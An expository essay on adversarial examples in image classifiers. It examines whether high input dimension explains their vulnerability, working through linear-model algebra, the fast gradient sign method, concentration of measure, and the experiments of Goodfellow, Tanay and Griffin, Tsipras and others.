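# Adversarial Examples and High-Dimensional Geometry: Does the Number of Dimensions Explain the Vulnerability?

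## What an adversarial example is, and how high-dimensional space differs from everyday space

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns photographs, and most of the classifiers are neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable weights. A training procedure tunes these weights until the program labels a set of example images correctly. In the best-known demonstration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change too faint for a person to notice, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

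Szegedy's group and Biggio's group found the weakness independently in 2013. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) lists some of the explanations that followed: networks are too nonlinear; networks are too linear; they were trained on too few examples; adversarial examples are the rare cases that any classifier gets wrong; images contain some features that survive small changes and others that don't. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli still find no consensus on why adversarial examples exist.

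A geometric account would explain networks' vulnerability by the number of dimensions in the space of possible inputs and by the shape and spacing of the regions inside it. The idea is attractive because spaces with thousands of dimensions behave strangely, but that strangeness may not be what makes networks fragile.

### Inputs, perturbations and distances

A classifier is a function that takes a list of n numbers and returns one label from a fixed set. The number n is the input dimension. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so n = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. Researchers usually rescale each value to lie between 0 and 1. Each image is then a point in a 3,072-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, just as three numbers between 0 and 1 specify a point in an ordinary cube.

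The classifier divides this cube into regions, one for each label. The decision boundary is the set of points where the label changes. An attacker starts from a correctly classified point x and adds a perturbation δ = (δ₁, …, δₙ), a list of n changes, hoping that x + δ falls on the wrong side of the boundary. Attackers usually choose δ using the gradient, the list of rates at which the model's output changes with each input coordinate.

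Two measures of the size of δ dominate the literature:

- The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²).
- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, max |δᵢ|.

The standard test dataset is CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, and the most common limit there is an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255. Image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so the attacker may change every value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the full range. The longest perturbation within the limit changes all 3,072 values by the full amount and has an ℓ2 length of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74.

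The conversion from ℓ∞ to Euclidean distance contains a factor of √n. With the per-pixel limit still at 8/255, the longest permitted perturbation grows to about 12.2 for a 224 by 224 colour image, where n = 150,528. Anyone who claims that vulnerability rises with n therefore has to say which distance stays fixed. Neither distance matches what people see. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that a change to one corner pixel and the same change to every pixel have equal ℓ∞ size, though they look nothing alike.

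Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, distinguish three definitions of a "wrong answer". Write f for the classifier, c for the true label, x for the original input and x′ for the altered one. The first definition requires only that the prediction change, f(x′) ≠ f(x). The second requires that the new prediction be wrong for the altered input, f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The third requires that the new prediction differ from the original input's true label, f(x′) ≠ c(x). The three nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the perturbation is too small to change what the picture shows. They differ for a perfect classifier, which has no adversarial examples under the second definition but may have plenty under the other two if a small perturbation can change the true label. The theorems about unavoidable adversarial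 examples don't all use the same definition, so they don't all cover the same classifiers.

### The puzzle of 2013

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for adversarial examples in networks that classified ordinary test images well, and found one close to every sample they tried. A network could therefore classify nearly every image correctly even though nearly every image had a misclassified one close to it. Tanay and Griffin describe this paradox in spatial terms, with classes that look well separated but also seem to touch everywhere.

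Szegedy and colleagues offered only an analogy. They suggested that the errors may form pockets of extremely low probability that are nevertheless "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so that a random test image almost never lands in one but always has one nearby. Tanay and Griffin turned the analogy into an actual classifier that sorts real numbers into positive and negative. It classifies every irrational number correctly and every rational number incorrectly. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability one, so the classifier gets a perfect score on any random test set. But every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, and each of these is an adversarial example.

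The paradox is therefore not a contradiction, but the picture has problems as a description of real networks. Tanay and Griffin ask how training would produce anything so odd. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested only that the strong nonlinearity of deep networks makes it possible. The picture also cannot be literally true, because the scores that a standard network computes vary continuously with the input. If the wrong label has the highest score by a clear margin at some point, it does so throughout a small ball around that point, so the pockets must have some width.

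Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily along an adversarial direction and found wrong answers over long unbroken stretches, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in fine pockets. Later evidence also challenged the idea that they lie in regions of low probability. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) cites an experiment on artificial data in which the attack kept the altered inputs on the surface that the data came from and still found errors, so adversarial examples need not lie where data are scarce.

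### Three ways in which everyday space misleads

The geometric accounts draw on a few facts about large n, all of which take only a little arithmetic.

When two points are chosen at random in the n-dimensional unit cube, their squared difference in each coordinate averages 1/6, so the squared distance between them averages n/6 and the distance is about √(n/6). In one, two and three dimensions, the mean distance is 0.333, 0.521 and 0.662, according to MathWorld's *Hypercube Line Picking*. For n = 3,072 it is about 22.6. The distance also varies little. Its standard deviation is about 0.24 once n is large, so nearly every pair of random points in 3,072 dimensions is between 22 and 23.4 apart. An adversarial perturbation of length 1.74 is only about one thirteenth of the typical distance between two random points.

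That comparison is limited evidence about the effect of dimension, because both lengths grow as √n and their ratio is 8/255 × √6, or 7.7%, for any n. It also uses random points in the cube, which look like television static. Photographs occupy a very unrepresentative part of the cube and lie closer to one another than random points do.

Two random directions in a room can make any angle, but in 3,072 dimensions they are almost always nearly perpendicular. Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, proves a version of this for vectors with n coordinates drawn independently from a bell curve. Their lengths are close to √n, and their scalar product averages zero with a standard deviation of √n. The cosine of the angle between them is the scalar product divided by the two lengths, so its typical size is √n/n = 1/√n. For n = 3,072 that is 0.018, which puts the angle within about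 one degree of a right angle.

If the decision boundary near an image is flat and 0.5 away, a perturbation aimed straight at it needs a length of 0.5 to reach it. A random perturbation typically moves the image towards or away from the boundary by only about 1/55 of the perturbation's length, so it would have to be about 28 long to move the image 0.5 in that direction. That is further than the distance between two random images. An image can therefore be very close to the boundary, and random noise will still hardly ever push it across. Tanay and Griffin give the same reason for why random noise does so little harm. The argument assumes that the boundary is roughly flat on this scale and that it is 0.5 away. It doesn't answer the harder question of why a trained network would put the boundary there rather than ten units away.

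The remaining fact is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator. On a sphere of radius 1, the band of points within 0.05 of the equator's plane covers 5% of the surface in three dimensions and more than 98% when n = 3,072. Wegner proves the bound for the solid ball, but at this n practically all of the ball's volume lies within 0.01 of its surface, so the surface behaves the same way. Any choice of equator gives the same result.

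As a result, a hemisphere, which holds half of the sphere's surface, holds over 99% of it when extended by 0.05 past the equator. Among all sets of a given area on a sphere, round caps such as a hemisphere grow the least when extended by a fixed distance. Nearly every point of the sphere therefore lies within 0.05 of any set that covers half of it, however scattered or jagged that set is.

Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that holds a fair share of the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give the formal version. For each distance ε, consider every set A that holds at least half of the probability, and ask how much probability lies further than ε from A. The concentration function α(ε) is the largest such leftover:

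α(ε) = sup { 1 − μ(A_ε) : μ(A) ≥ 1/2 },

where μ(A) is the probability of A and A_ε is A together with everything within ε of it. On high-dimensional spheres, with points spread evenly, α(ε) falls exponentially fast as ε grows.

This result interested people studying adversarial examples because it applies to a classifier regardless of how the classifier works. Let A be the error set, all the inputs that a given classifier gets wrong. If A is large enough, nearly every input is close to an error. As the number of dimensions grows, even a quite small share of inputs can be large enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, treats the result as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. The result depends heavily on the assumption that points are spread evenly, and real photographs are not.

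### The two faulty intuitions

In section 7 of their 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the apparent strangeness of adversarial examples to two bad intuitions. First, we live in three dimensions and are not used to small effects in hundreds of dimensions adding up to a large one. Second, many people expect a model of low capacity, meaning one that can represent only a limited set of functions, to be unable to make many different confident predictions. Some such models do behave that way, but a linear model, one of the simplest classifiers, can make confident predictions far from its training data.

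The intuition about space concerns only how n small changes add up when each is chosen to push the output the same way. It does not involve concentration of measure. The 2014 argument depends on the model responding roughly linearly to its inputs, however the data are spread. The concentration argument applies to any model but requires widely spread data. Both are called "high-dimensional geometry", but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The intuition about low-capacity models has little to do with dimension.

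### What an explanation has to account for

It is not hard to think of a reason why adversarial examples might exist. It is much harder to account for everything that experimenters have observed about them:

- Nearly every input has one. Salvatore and colleagues report a standard network that classifies 94.78% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 0%. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs still classified correctly under the strongest attacks tried within a stated perturbation size, here 8/255 per colour value.
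- They are small. A theorem that guarantees an error within a distance of 10 does not explain errors at a distance of 1.74 or less.
- Random noise of the same size does little, as Szegedy and colleagues found when they compared the two. It is also a poor substitute in training. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on noisy images of handwritten digits, the networks still got 86.2% and 90.4% of adversarial examples wrong, against 89.4% for a network trained without noise.
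- They transfer: an example made against one model often fools another with a different design or different training images. The models even tend to agree on the wrong answer. In the same 2014 experiments, where a neural network and a simple linear classifier both failed on an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Nobody would expect that of errors scattered about like rational numbers.
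- The perturbations that fool networks do not fool people, who are looking at the same pixels. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody can compute a gradient through a human viewer and tailor the attack accordingly. Still, a large n evidently does not make every observer fragile to the same changes.
- Adversarial training works, up to a point. It means training a model on adversarial examples made against it, with the correct labels. In 2014 it cut the error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, though only against a quick one-step attack, and later attacks are stronger. Under a much tougher battery of attacks, one of the robust CIFAR-10 networks that Salvatore and colleagues examined reaches a robust accuracy of 71.07%. Its images have 3,072 dimensions, exactly as many as those of the network that scored zero, so the difference between the two must come from something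 other than n.

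## A linear classifier: many small changes that add up

The 2014 argument starts with a linear classifier, for which the effect of n takes only a few lines of algebra. Such a classifier has one weight for each input coordinate. It multiplies every coordinate by its weight and adds the products to get a score,

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

and it answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Most linear classifiers also add a constant to the score, which makes no difference to the argument.

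### How the changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* begins by arguing that, because an image file stores each coordinate at one of only 256 levels, a classifier should not change its answer when every coordinate changes by less than one level.

Suppose an attacker may change each coordinate by at most ε. The new score is w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ, so the perturbation moves the score by

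w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ.

The attacker can choose each term separately. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative, so that δᵢ = ε × sign(wᵢ). Each term then contributes ε|wᵢ|, and the total is

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. Reversing every sign lowers the score by the same amount. As n grows, the largest change to any one coordinate stays at ε, while the change in the score grows in proportion to n. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography": the score depends only on the signal that lines up with the weights, however faint that signal is beside everything else in the picture.

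If the attacker instead picks each sign at random, most of the terms cancel. The change in the score averages zero, with a standard deviation of ε√(w₁² + … + wₙ²), which is about εm√n when the weights are of similar size. Well-chosen signs therefore move the score about √n times as far as random ones, or 100 times as far when n = 10,000.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proves a version of this for straight-line distance. For a linear classifier, the greatest length at which at most 1% of random perturbations change the answer averages between 0.31√n and 1.07√n times the length of the shortest adversarial perturbation. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) covers the cases between random and adversarial perturbations, where an attacker can choose any perturbation within a random k-dimensional subspace. The attacker then needs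 a perturbation about √(n/k) times as long as the shortest one in the full space, which is only about ten times as long when the attacker controls 1% of the dimensions.

Rounding can change a pixel by as much as an attack does, but the signs of the rounding errors have nothing to do with the weights. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) finds that attacks have the same √n advantage over several kinds of noise, and its analysis correctly predicts that classifiers tolerate coarse rounding of pixel values.

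A large n doesn't guarantee the full factor of √n. If only one weight is nonzero, choosing the signs carefully gains the attacker nothing, because only one coordinate affects the score. In general, the advantage is the sum of the absolute weights divided by the square root of the sum of their squares, which can be anything from 1 to √n. It reaches √n only when all the weights have the same absolute value. The advantage therefore depends roughly on the number of inputs that carry comparable weight, which can be far smaller than n.

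### Ten thousand weak inputs

Suppose each input has 10,000 coordinates, and the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each coordinate equals 0.03 × y plus independent bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single coordinate matches the label 51.2% of the time, which is barely better than chance.

The classifier gives every coordinate a weight of 1 and adds them up. The 10,000 signals of 0.03 all point the same way and contribute 300 in the direction of the label. The noise partly cancels, so the standard deviation of its sum is √10,000 = 100. The classifier makes a mistake only when the noise sums to more than 300, or three standard deviations, against the label, so its accuracy is 99.87%.

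An attacker who knows the label shifts every coordinate by 0.06 against it, or 6% of the standard deviation of the coordinate's noise. Each coordinate then equals −0.03 × y plus noise, just as it would for an input with the opposite label. The sum now averages 300 in the wrong direction, and accuracy falls to 0.13%.

Random shifts of the same size barely change the accuracy. If each coordinate moves up or down by 0.06 at random, the shifts add noise with a standard deviation of 6 to the sum. The combined standard deviation rises from 100 to √(100² + 6²), or about 100.2, and accuracy falls from 99.87% to 99.86%. Random shifts would have to be 2.83 per coordinate, nearly three times the standard deviation of the existing noise, to lower accuracy to 84%, while an attacker who chooses the right signs needs shifts of only 0.02.

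Summing the coordinates makes the classifier accurate because 10,000 nearly useless signals add up to a reliable answer, but it also lets 10,000 tiny shifts add up to a wrong one. A better choice of weights wouldn't help much. Fawzi and colleagues show that if a linear classifier makes almost no mistakes on two equally common classes, the average distance from an input to its decision boundary can be at most about half the distance between the two class averages. Here the averages are 0.06 × √10,000 = 6 apart, and the average input is 3 from the boundary, so the plain sum is already about as robust as an accurate linear classifier can be. Two inputs of the same class are typically 141 apart, far more than the distance between the class averages, but n is large enough for a classifier to tell the classes apart anyway.

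The example simplifies a model from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Their model adds a strong coordinate, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite the other 5%. They prove that in this model any classifier with at least 99% accuracy, linear or not, gets at most 19% of inputs right when an attacker may shift every coordinate by twice the weak signal. This is because the accuracy above 95% has to come from the weak coordinates, all of which the attacker can reverse.

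But a classifier with the same 10,001 inputs that ignores the weak coordinates and uses only the strong one is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues show that when the weak signals are at least 4/√n each, ordinary training of a standard linear classifier gives the fragile solution, with accuracy above 99% before the attack and below 1% after it. Adversarial training instead gives the weak coordinates zero weight. The large n allows a fragile classifier to be more accurate before the attack, but a robust classifier is still available.

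They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of 28 by 28 greyscale digits (n = 784). With ordinary training, accuracy on test digits was 92.10%. It fell to 14.95% when an attacker could change each pixel by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The absolute values of this classifier's weights add up to 41.08, so the attack can move any score by 0.2 × 41.08, or about 8.2. If the weights were all the same size, changing each pixel by 0.2 up or down at random would typically move the score by only about 0.3. The weights vary in size, so the typical change is somewhat larger.

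In another experiment they ranked the pixels by how well each predicted the label and gave the classifier only the best ones. Ordinary training on a few strong pixels produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training on all 784. Adding weaker pixels raised accuracy and lowered robustness, as the model predicts. The experiment can't separate the effect of the number of pixels from the effect of their quality, though, because each pixel they added was weaker than the ones before.

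### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network isn't linear, but over a short enough distance its output changes almost as a linear function would. Let J be the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's output matches the correct label. A small perturbation δ changes the loss by approximately δ·∇J, where ∇J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This has the same form as w·δ, with the gradient in place of the weights, so the best perturbation also has the same form:

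δ = ε × sign(∇J).

This is the fast gradient sign method from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It is fast because it computes the gradient only once, using backpropagation, as training does. Szegedy and colleagues had used a search that took a lot of computation for each image. For a linear classifier with two classes, the fast gradient sign method is exact and finds the most damaging perturbation within the limit.

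In 2014 the method worked on models ranging from linear classifiers to deep networks. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it raised the error rate of a linear classifier that separated 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A softmax classifier, a linear model with one score for each of the ten digits, misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. Another maxout network misclassified 87.15% of altered CIFAR-10 images with ε = 0.1, after preprocessing that gave the pixel values a standard deviation of about 0.5. The panda image was made with the same method at ε = 0.007, about the smallest change that can be stored in an 8-bit image.

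An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so anyone can see the change. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that a pixel in MNIST records little more than "ink" or "no ink", so a person can still read the altered digits easily. Tanay and Griffin object that a change this visible makes the linear models poor evidence about the panda. The perturbation that fools the linear classifier of 3s and 7s looks roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, which is a sensible thing for such a classifier to respond to, whereas the panda's perturbation looks like static. The truly linear models therefore confirm the algebra, but the imperceptible changes come from a deep network, and the argument explains those only if deep networks are nearly linear too.

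The method is now only a weak test of robustness because it measures the gradient at the original image and makes a single jump to the edge of the permitted range. If the gradient changes along the way, the jump can miss errors within the range. Stronger attacks take many small steps, recalculate the gradient after each one and pull the image back whenever it leaves the range. Tsipras and colleagues used such an attack in 2018 on a network with ordinary MNIST training. The network classified 0.05% of the images correctly at ε = 0.2 and none at ε = 0.3. The maxout network of 2014 still classified about a tenth of its one-step examples correctly at ε = 0.25, though it was a different network.

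The weakness matters most when testing defences. A network can withstand the one-step attack just because its gradient at the original image points in a direction that doesn't help the attacker, and Tsipras and colleagues note that many proposed training methods later turned out not to work. Researchers now want a defence to withstand a range of attacks, such as the set that Salvatore and colleagues used. But any errors the one-step method does find are real, so the error rates from 2014 are, if anything, too low.

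### The ordinary score grows too

Tanay and Griffin also object to the algebraic argument itself. The ordinary score w·x is a sum of n terms too, so if the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as n increases, it grows in proportion to n, just as the attack's effect does. Whether the attack's change of εmn flips the classification depends on its size relative to the ordinary score, and that ratio stays the same. They conclude that high-dimensional problems are not necessarily more prone to adversarial examples, and their test on enlarged MNIST digits supported this conclusion.

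They then built a high-dimensional problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels, so n = 10,000. The left half is random noise, and the right half is solid black in one class and solid white in the other. They trained a linear classifier on 5,000 images of each class, and it separated the two classes perfectly, even on images it had not seen. Its weights were close to 0 on the left half and close to 1 on the right.

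An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach this classifier's decision boundary. Going the same distance again turns black into white and produces an ordinary image of the other class. Any person would agree with the classifier about these images, so they are not adversarial.

The half-noise images and the worked example both have 10,000 inputs. A half-noise image scores 2,500 above or below the boundary, since each of the 5,000 right-hand pixels is 0.5 away from mid-grey. Shifting each pixel by 0.06 in the worst direction moves the score by 5,000 × 0.06 = 300, which leaves 2,200. In the worked example, the same shift moves the score by 600, and the signal is only 300. The formula εmn is correct in both cases, but the amount of signal per coordinate differs, and that amount does not depend on n.

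A classifier trained on the same images can be made vulnerable without changing n. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images in each class with pure noise and kept their labels, so that no classifier could get below 2.5% error except by memorising. With regularisation, a penalty during training that limits how closely a model fits individual examples, the weights hardly changed and the adversarial examples were very weak. Without regularisation, the classifier fitted every training image, including about 500 meaningless ones, and strong adversarial examples appeared. Their perturbations were faint and grainy like the panda's, even though the classifier was linear. The large n contributed, because a classifier with 5,000 right-hand pixels to use can easily memorise 500 images, but the strong adversarial examples appeared only when it was trained on the noise images without regularisation.

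### Testing the objection on the weak inputs

The half-noise images show that a large n is not enough, but n could still matter when the inputs are weak. To find out whether it does, we can vary only n in the worked example, keeping the signal at 0.03 per coordinate, the noise at 1 and the attack at 0.06. The last column below divides the attack's effect on the score by the score's typical size, counting both signal and noise.

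| Inputs (n) | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack's effect ÷ typical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.2% | 48.8% | 0.06 |
| 100 | 61.8% | 38.2% | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 82.9% | 17.1% | 1.38 |
| 10,000 | 99.87% | 0.13% | 1.90 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | 1.99 |

Tanay and Griffin are right about large n. The ratio levels off at 2, because the attack's effect is twice the signal and both grow in proportion to n. Going from 10,000 inputs to 100,000 hardly changes the ratio. Their assumption fails for small n, because most of the score is noise, which grows only as √n. The attack's effect grows faster, so in this range adding inputs does make the attack relatively stronger.

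The assumption also fails at the start of a network's training. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) points out that the usual method of setting starting weights makes a typical weight shrink as 1/√n, in order to keep ordinary outputs the same size whatever n is. The attack's effect, εmn, then grows as ε√n while the ordinary output doesn't grow. Starting weights are random and unrelated to the images, so the ordinary score is all noise, as in the top rows of the table.

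The accuracy column matters more than the ratio, however. With one input, an attack of 0.06 is already twice the signal, but nobody would call the result an adversarial example, because the classifier was barely better than guessing before the attack. The puzzle concerns classifiers that are both accurate and fragile, so it makes sense to hold accuracy at 99.87% and ask how large an attack has to be to reverse it. The signal in each coordinate must then be 3/√n, and the attacker must shift each coordinate by 6/√n. With nine inputs the shift is 2, which is twice the standard deviation of the noise and hard to miss. With 10,000 inputs it is 0.06, and with a million it is 0.006.

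The number of dimensions therefore still matters, but only when a model gets its accuracy from many inputs that are each weak. Such small signals add up to a reliable answer only when n is large, and an attacker can reverse them with small changes. If the accuracy comes from a few strong inputs, or if every input is strong as in the half-noise images, adding dimensions doesn't create this vulnerability.

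Even this form holds only for the per-coordinate limit. A shift of 6/√n in each of n coordinates has a straight-line length of 6, whatever n is. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, found the same difference between the two kinds of limit in models that predict a number instead of a class. In one of their examples, each of n inputs equals the target divided by √n, plus noise with a variance of 1/n. As inputs are added, the ordinary error falls to zero, while the error under a fixed ℓ∞ attack grows without limit. Part of that growth comes from the set-up, because the inputs shrink as 1/√n while the attack stays the same size. If the attack shrank at the same rate, its effect would stay constant. An ℓ2 attack of fixed length also has a constant effect in this example. In another of their set-ups, adding inputs made the model more robust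 to ℓ2 attacks but less robust to ℓ∞ attacks.

Whether real pictures resemble the 10,000 weak inputs or the half-noise images depends partly on the classifier. Fawzi and colleagues give an example with square images that contain a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. The vertical images are also slightly brighter overall. In a 50 by 50 image, the brightness offset from neutral is only 0.002 per pixel, about half of one level in an 8-bit file. A linear classifier can't use the direction of the line, because the classes are not linearly separable without the brightness difference, so the best it can do is add up the pixels. That gives perfect accuracy, but an attacker can reverse the classification by changing each pixel by slightly more than 0.002. A classifier that multiplies pairs of pixels can use the direction of the line. They calculated the difference for the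 smallest case, 2 by 2 images with a brightness offset of 0.05, where fooling the linear classifier takes a perturbation of length 0.1 and fooling the one that multiplies pixels takes 0.71.

They suspect that many vision tasks are like this for linear models. Objects in photographs vary so much in position and shape that the average images of two classes look similar, so a linear classifier has only weak signals to add up. For handwritten 4s and 5s, the average perturbation needed to fool a linear classifier was about a tenth of the distance from a digit to the nearest digit of the other class.

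## Simple models that are confident almost everywhere

A low-capacity model can be confident about almost every input, as a curve with just two parameters shows. The second faulty intuition of 2014 was that such a model can be confident about only a few. If that were true, confident mistakes throughout the input space would be a sign that the model had too much capacity, and a smaller model would fix them.

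### A curve and a bump

Logistic regression converts a linear classifier's score into a probability. With a single input x, it has a weight w and a constant b:

p(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(wx + b)).

Suppose the training data lie between −3 and 3, with the negative examples on the left and the positive ones on the right, and training gives w = 2 and b = 0. The probability of "positive" is 50% at x = 0, 88% at x = 1 and 99.8% at x = 3. At x = 10, far from any data, the probability of "negative" is about two in a billion. The model gives one of the answers more than 99% probability wherever |wx + b| exceeds 4.6, which here is everywhere outside the interval from −2.3 to 2.3. A model with two parameters therefore gives near-certain answers on both unbounded sides of that interval, and its confidence keeps rising as x moves away from the data.

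Low capacity limits the shape of the regions where the model is confident, but not their size. The model can't, for example, confidently predict "positive" on a short interval and "negative" on both sides of it. Having few parameters doesn't guarantee modest confidence near the data either. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites one result that logistic regression is inherently overconfident even with a large dataset and few parameters, and another that a model's structure affects the quality of its confidence estimates more than its size does.

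A radial basis function (RBF) unit also has two parameters when there is one input, a centre μ and a positive number γ that sets the width:

p(y = 1 | x) = exp(−γ(x − μ)²).

With γ = 1, the probability exceeds 99% only within 0.1 of the centre and 50% only within 0.83. At a distance of 3 it is about 0.01%. For n inputs, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives the formula exp((x − μ)ᵀβ(x − μ)), where the matrix β must be negative definite so that the response falls in every direction from μ. A probability near zero is still a confident prediction that the input is not in that class. The advantage appears when each class has its own unit, as with ten digits, because far from all the centres every unit gives a low probability and no digit is predicted confidently.

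RBF networks, however, generalize poorly. If a handwritten 7 moves a few pixels to the side, many of its pixel values change, and it lands far from the RBF unit's centre even though it is still a 7. Goodfellow and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between precision and recall. A linear unit responds to everything in a certain direction, which includes most members of a class but also many inputs that don't belong to it. An RBF unit responds to few inputs outside the class but misses many members. They tried to combine the strengths of both in deep RBF networks and other models built from quadratic units, but every version that damped its responses enough to resist attack had a high error rate on its training data.

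A shallow RBF network attacked on MNIST with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.25 misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits. Its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test digits. (With ten classes, confidence can fall below 10% only if the probabilities don't have to add up to one.) The linear softmax classifier got nearly every altered digit wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3% in its mistakes.

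The RBF network still gives wrong answers under attack, but its mistakes are easy to spot because its confidence in them is low. Since that confidence averages 1.2%, at most 12% of the mistakes can have had a confidence of 10% or more. A user who discarded every answer below 10% would therefore have caught at least 88% of the mistakes, but would also have discarded some ordinary digits. The one-step attack doesn't look for confident mistakes, so the test can't rule them out.

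### Pure noise

The clearest test of the intuition used random noise as input. Goodfellow and colleagues gave classifiers trained on MNIST 10,000 inputs, each made of 784 independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They gave a CIFAR-10 network 1,000 such inputs of 3,072 numbers each. Because noise doesn't show any digit or object, they counted an error whenever a classifier gave any class a probability above 50%.

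| Classifier | Errors on noise | Average confidence in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (MNIST) | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Maxout network, softmax output (MNIST) | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network, separate output for each digit (MNIST) | 68% | 87.9% |
| Convolutional maxout network (CIFAR-10) | 93.4% | 84.4% |
| RBF network (MNIST) | 0% | none |

Softmax regression on MNIST has only 7,850 parameters, yet it was confident about most of the noise. The deep network did worse, but capacity can't be the whole reason, because changing only its output layer cut the errors from 98.35% to 68%. Softmax probabilities for the ten classes must add up to one, whereas separate outputs can all be low at once. The errors were also spread very unevenly across classes. The maxout network classified 45.3% of its noise errors as 5s and none as 8s, and the CIFAR-10 network classified 49.7% of its errors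 as frogs and none as ships.

These inputs are a long way from any image, however. About two thirds of the numbers in each one fall outside the range from 0 to 1 that MNIST pixels occupy. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, kept their noise within the valid range. They shuffled the pixels of training images or drew pixels at random, then blurred the result. An MNIST network had an average confidence of 46.3% on this noise, against 99.1% on test digits, so it was far less sure of noise than of digits. For a CIFAR-10 network the figures were 82.5% and 94.9%. The effect is therefore weaker inside the cube of valid images, at least for digits, than the 2014 figures suggest. (Salvatore and colleagues later measured how much of that cube a network assigns to one class.)

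### The case against overfitting

Another early explanation of adversarial examples was overfitting. On this account, a network with more capacity than the training data can constrain fits the training examples but behaves arbitrarily everywhere else, including right next to them.

The low-capacity linear models were evidence against the overfitting explanation, because they had adversarial examples and also made confident errors on noise. Models that overfit in arbitrary ways should also make unrelated mistakes. But even the RBF network, which works on a different principle, chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. Picking at random among the nine wrong digits would give about 11%.

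Averaging networks should also help if each one makes different errors. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged twelve maxout networks with different random starting weights, and an attack on the whole group still produced an error rate of 91.1%. An attack designed against only one of the twelve produced an error rate of 87.9%. They also tested a model that learns what digits look like as well as how to label them, to see whether this would make it confident only about real digits. It misclassified 0.88% of ordinary digits and 97.5% of adversarial ones.

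Overfitting can produce adversarial examples, as it did when Tanay and Griffin trained a linear classifier without regularisation, but the 2014 experiments show that overfitting isn't necessary.

### Larger networks under adversarial training

Extra capacity turned out to help models resist adversarial examples. With enough units, a network with a hidden layer can give different answers at different training points while staying constant around each one, which a linear model can't do. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on adversarial digits, its error on the altered training digits never reached zero, so they enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer.

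Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied how a network's size affects its robustness. A robust classifier has to separate the training points along with the small cube of permitted perturbations around each one. A straight boundary that separates the points may cut through the corners of the cubes, so the robust boundary often has to be more complicated. They started with an MNIST network that had two convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters, and kept doubling its size. Under adversarial training with a multi-step attack at ε = 0.3, low-capacity networks gave every image the same label, even though ordinary training could make them accurate. As the networks grew, their loss on adversarial examples fell. A larger MNIST network reached a robust accuracy of 89.3%, and the best CIFAR-10 network reached 45.8% at ε = 8/255.

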